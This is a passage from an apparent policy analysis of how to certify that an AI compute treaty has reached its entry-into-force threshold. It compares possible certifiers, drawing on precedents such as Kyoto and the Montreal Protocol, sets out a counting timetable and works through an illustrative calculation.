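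A new treaty secretariat could do the measuring. No published proposal appears to task an agency with certifying a compute share, but *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes closest. Its agency would have a chip-tracking division, receive registers of members' chips and send inspectors. It would treat a broken chip as working until it had certified the chip's destruction, which would help with counting because owners couldn't lower their totals just by declaring chips broken. A member challenged by another would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Unresolved disputes would go to a council of 15 states.

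That agency would not exist until the treaty took effect, too late to certify its entry into force. Article 25 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets states agree to apply part of a treaty provisionally, so signatories could set up the secretariat and open their registers before the rest took effect. Unless they agreed otherwise, any signatory could stop applying the treaty provisionally by giving notice that it did not intend to join. Making the agency neutral is harder, because five of the council's seats are reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The United States and China would therefore both help to oversee the body that counted their chips.

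An expert panel would keep governments further from the decision, especially if it followed Kyoto's rules on who may review whom. It could weigh a ratifying state's serial numbers against an analyst's guess about a state that hasn't ratified, and publish its reasons. But the panel would have no data of its own, and a state that disliked its figure would attack the choice of experts. It would also have to work much faster than Kyoto's reviewers, who had 47 weeks. That seems possible, since five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI.

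A contracted data firm already has figures for states that have not joined, which the panel lacks. Epoch AI updated its data on chip sales and chip imports in November 2026. A firm could produce a count in weeks, and a treaty body could replace it if its work was poor. But it has no right to enter a data centre, and China would probably not trust an American firm. The firm also could not decide a dispute about its own numbers.

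The ratifying states could also vote to bring the treaty into force. When the International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 fell short of the shares of trade it required, the governments that had accepted it met in London in June 2003 and decided to bring it into force among themselves that October. Such a meeting would be hard to accuse of exceeding its authority, because the states deciding are the ones that will be bound.

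For a compute treaty, that freedom is also a danger because forty states with few chips could outvote the one state that had joined only because of the threshold. Requiring the consent of every large holder would prevent this but would give each of them a veto after ratification. The record of cocoa agreements is also discouraging. Of six consecutive agreements since 1972, five had never definitively entered into force when the United Nations published its handbook, although commodity agreements often operate provisionally.

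| Certifier | Access to data | Neutrality | Speed | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General with a table | Only what the table contains | High | Days | Refers them back to states |
| New secretariat | Good for members, poor for outsiders | Depends on its council | Slow to set up, then months | Council decides |
| Expert panel | Whatever states and analysts supply | Fairly high, if states accept the members | Months | Gives reasons, but needs an appeal body |
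| Data firm | Best for outsiders, no right of inspection | Low in the eyes of some states | Weeks | Can correct figures, not settle claims |
| Vote of ratifiers | None of its own | Low | Weeks, or never | Final if states agree |

No candidate does well in every column, so the most workable arrangement would divide the job. Several data firms would estimate the outsiders' compute, an expert panel would check the coalition's and make the finding, and the Secretary-General would announce it. If the count had failed for several years, the ratifiers could vote instead, provided every state could then choose whether to take part.

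### From declaration to announcement

The treaty can set out the whole sequence, because its clauses on entry into force apply from adoption. The suggested timetable below is in days from the reference date.

| Day | Step | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The treaty fixes the unit, the rule for assigning chips and the treatment of disputed territories. Signatories appoint the panel and apply the counting articles provisionally. | Partial: a preparatory committee confirmed the tonnage data for the treaty that created the IMO |
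| 30 | Ratifying states submit lists of the chips they had on day 0. The depositary refuses an instrument that comes without one. | Yes: the 2010 protocol on hazardous cargo |
| 30–100 | The panel looks for random serial numbers and lowers any figure that a state cannot support. | Partial: Kyoto's reviewers adjusted figures, but only after entry into force |
| 30–100 | Three firms estimate the outsiders' compute on day 0 and disclose the sources they share. | Partial: UNEP estimated non-members' use of CFCs |
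| 100–130 | Outsiders may correct their figures if they provide evidence. | Partial: UNEP set a deadline for objections but asked for no proof |
| 140 | The panel calculates the share and orders a full check if the result is less than 5 points above the threshold. | Partial: the IMO's check of ballast water tonnage, without a margin set in advance |
| 140–170 | States may object. Arbitrators rule by day 170, or the panel's figure stands. | None for a count of this kind |
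| 175 | The panel reports to the depositary, who announces the finding. | Yes: the Montreal Protocol |
| After 175 | The finding stands, except in cases of fraud. | None among the treaties compared earlier |

A state that ratifies after day 30 would submit its figure for the same reference date. Once verified, that figure would replace the firms' estimate, and the panel would recalculate the share. The reference date would need to move at least once a year because countries' stocks grow at different rates.

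Some of the most important steps have no full precedent. No treaty body has sent inspectors into commercial data centres to count chips, let alone before its treaty was in force. Outsiders can also ignore the invitation to correct their figures, leaving the panel to proceed without them.

The procedure might apply to the illustrative count as follows. The coalition declares 72 units, and the panel strikes out one that inspectors cannot find. The three firms estimate the outsiders' total at 27, 29 and 34 units, so the panel uses the median of 29. The coalition therefore has 71 of 100 units, or 71 per cent. If the threshold is 60 per cent, the result is well outside the margin and the Secretary-General can announce it on day 175. If the threshold is 70 per cent, the panel has to order a full check, which might take another two months. If that check finds that 3 of the coalition's units are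 in an outside state, the share falls to 68 per cent and the treaty does not enter into force.
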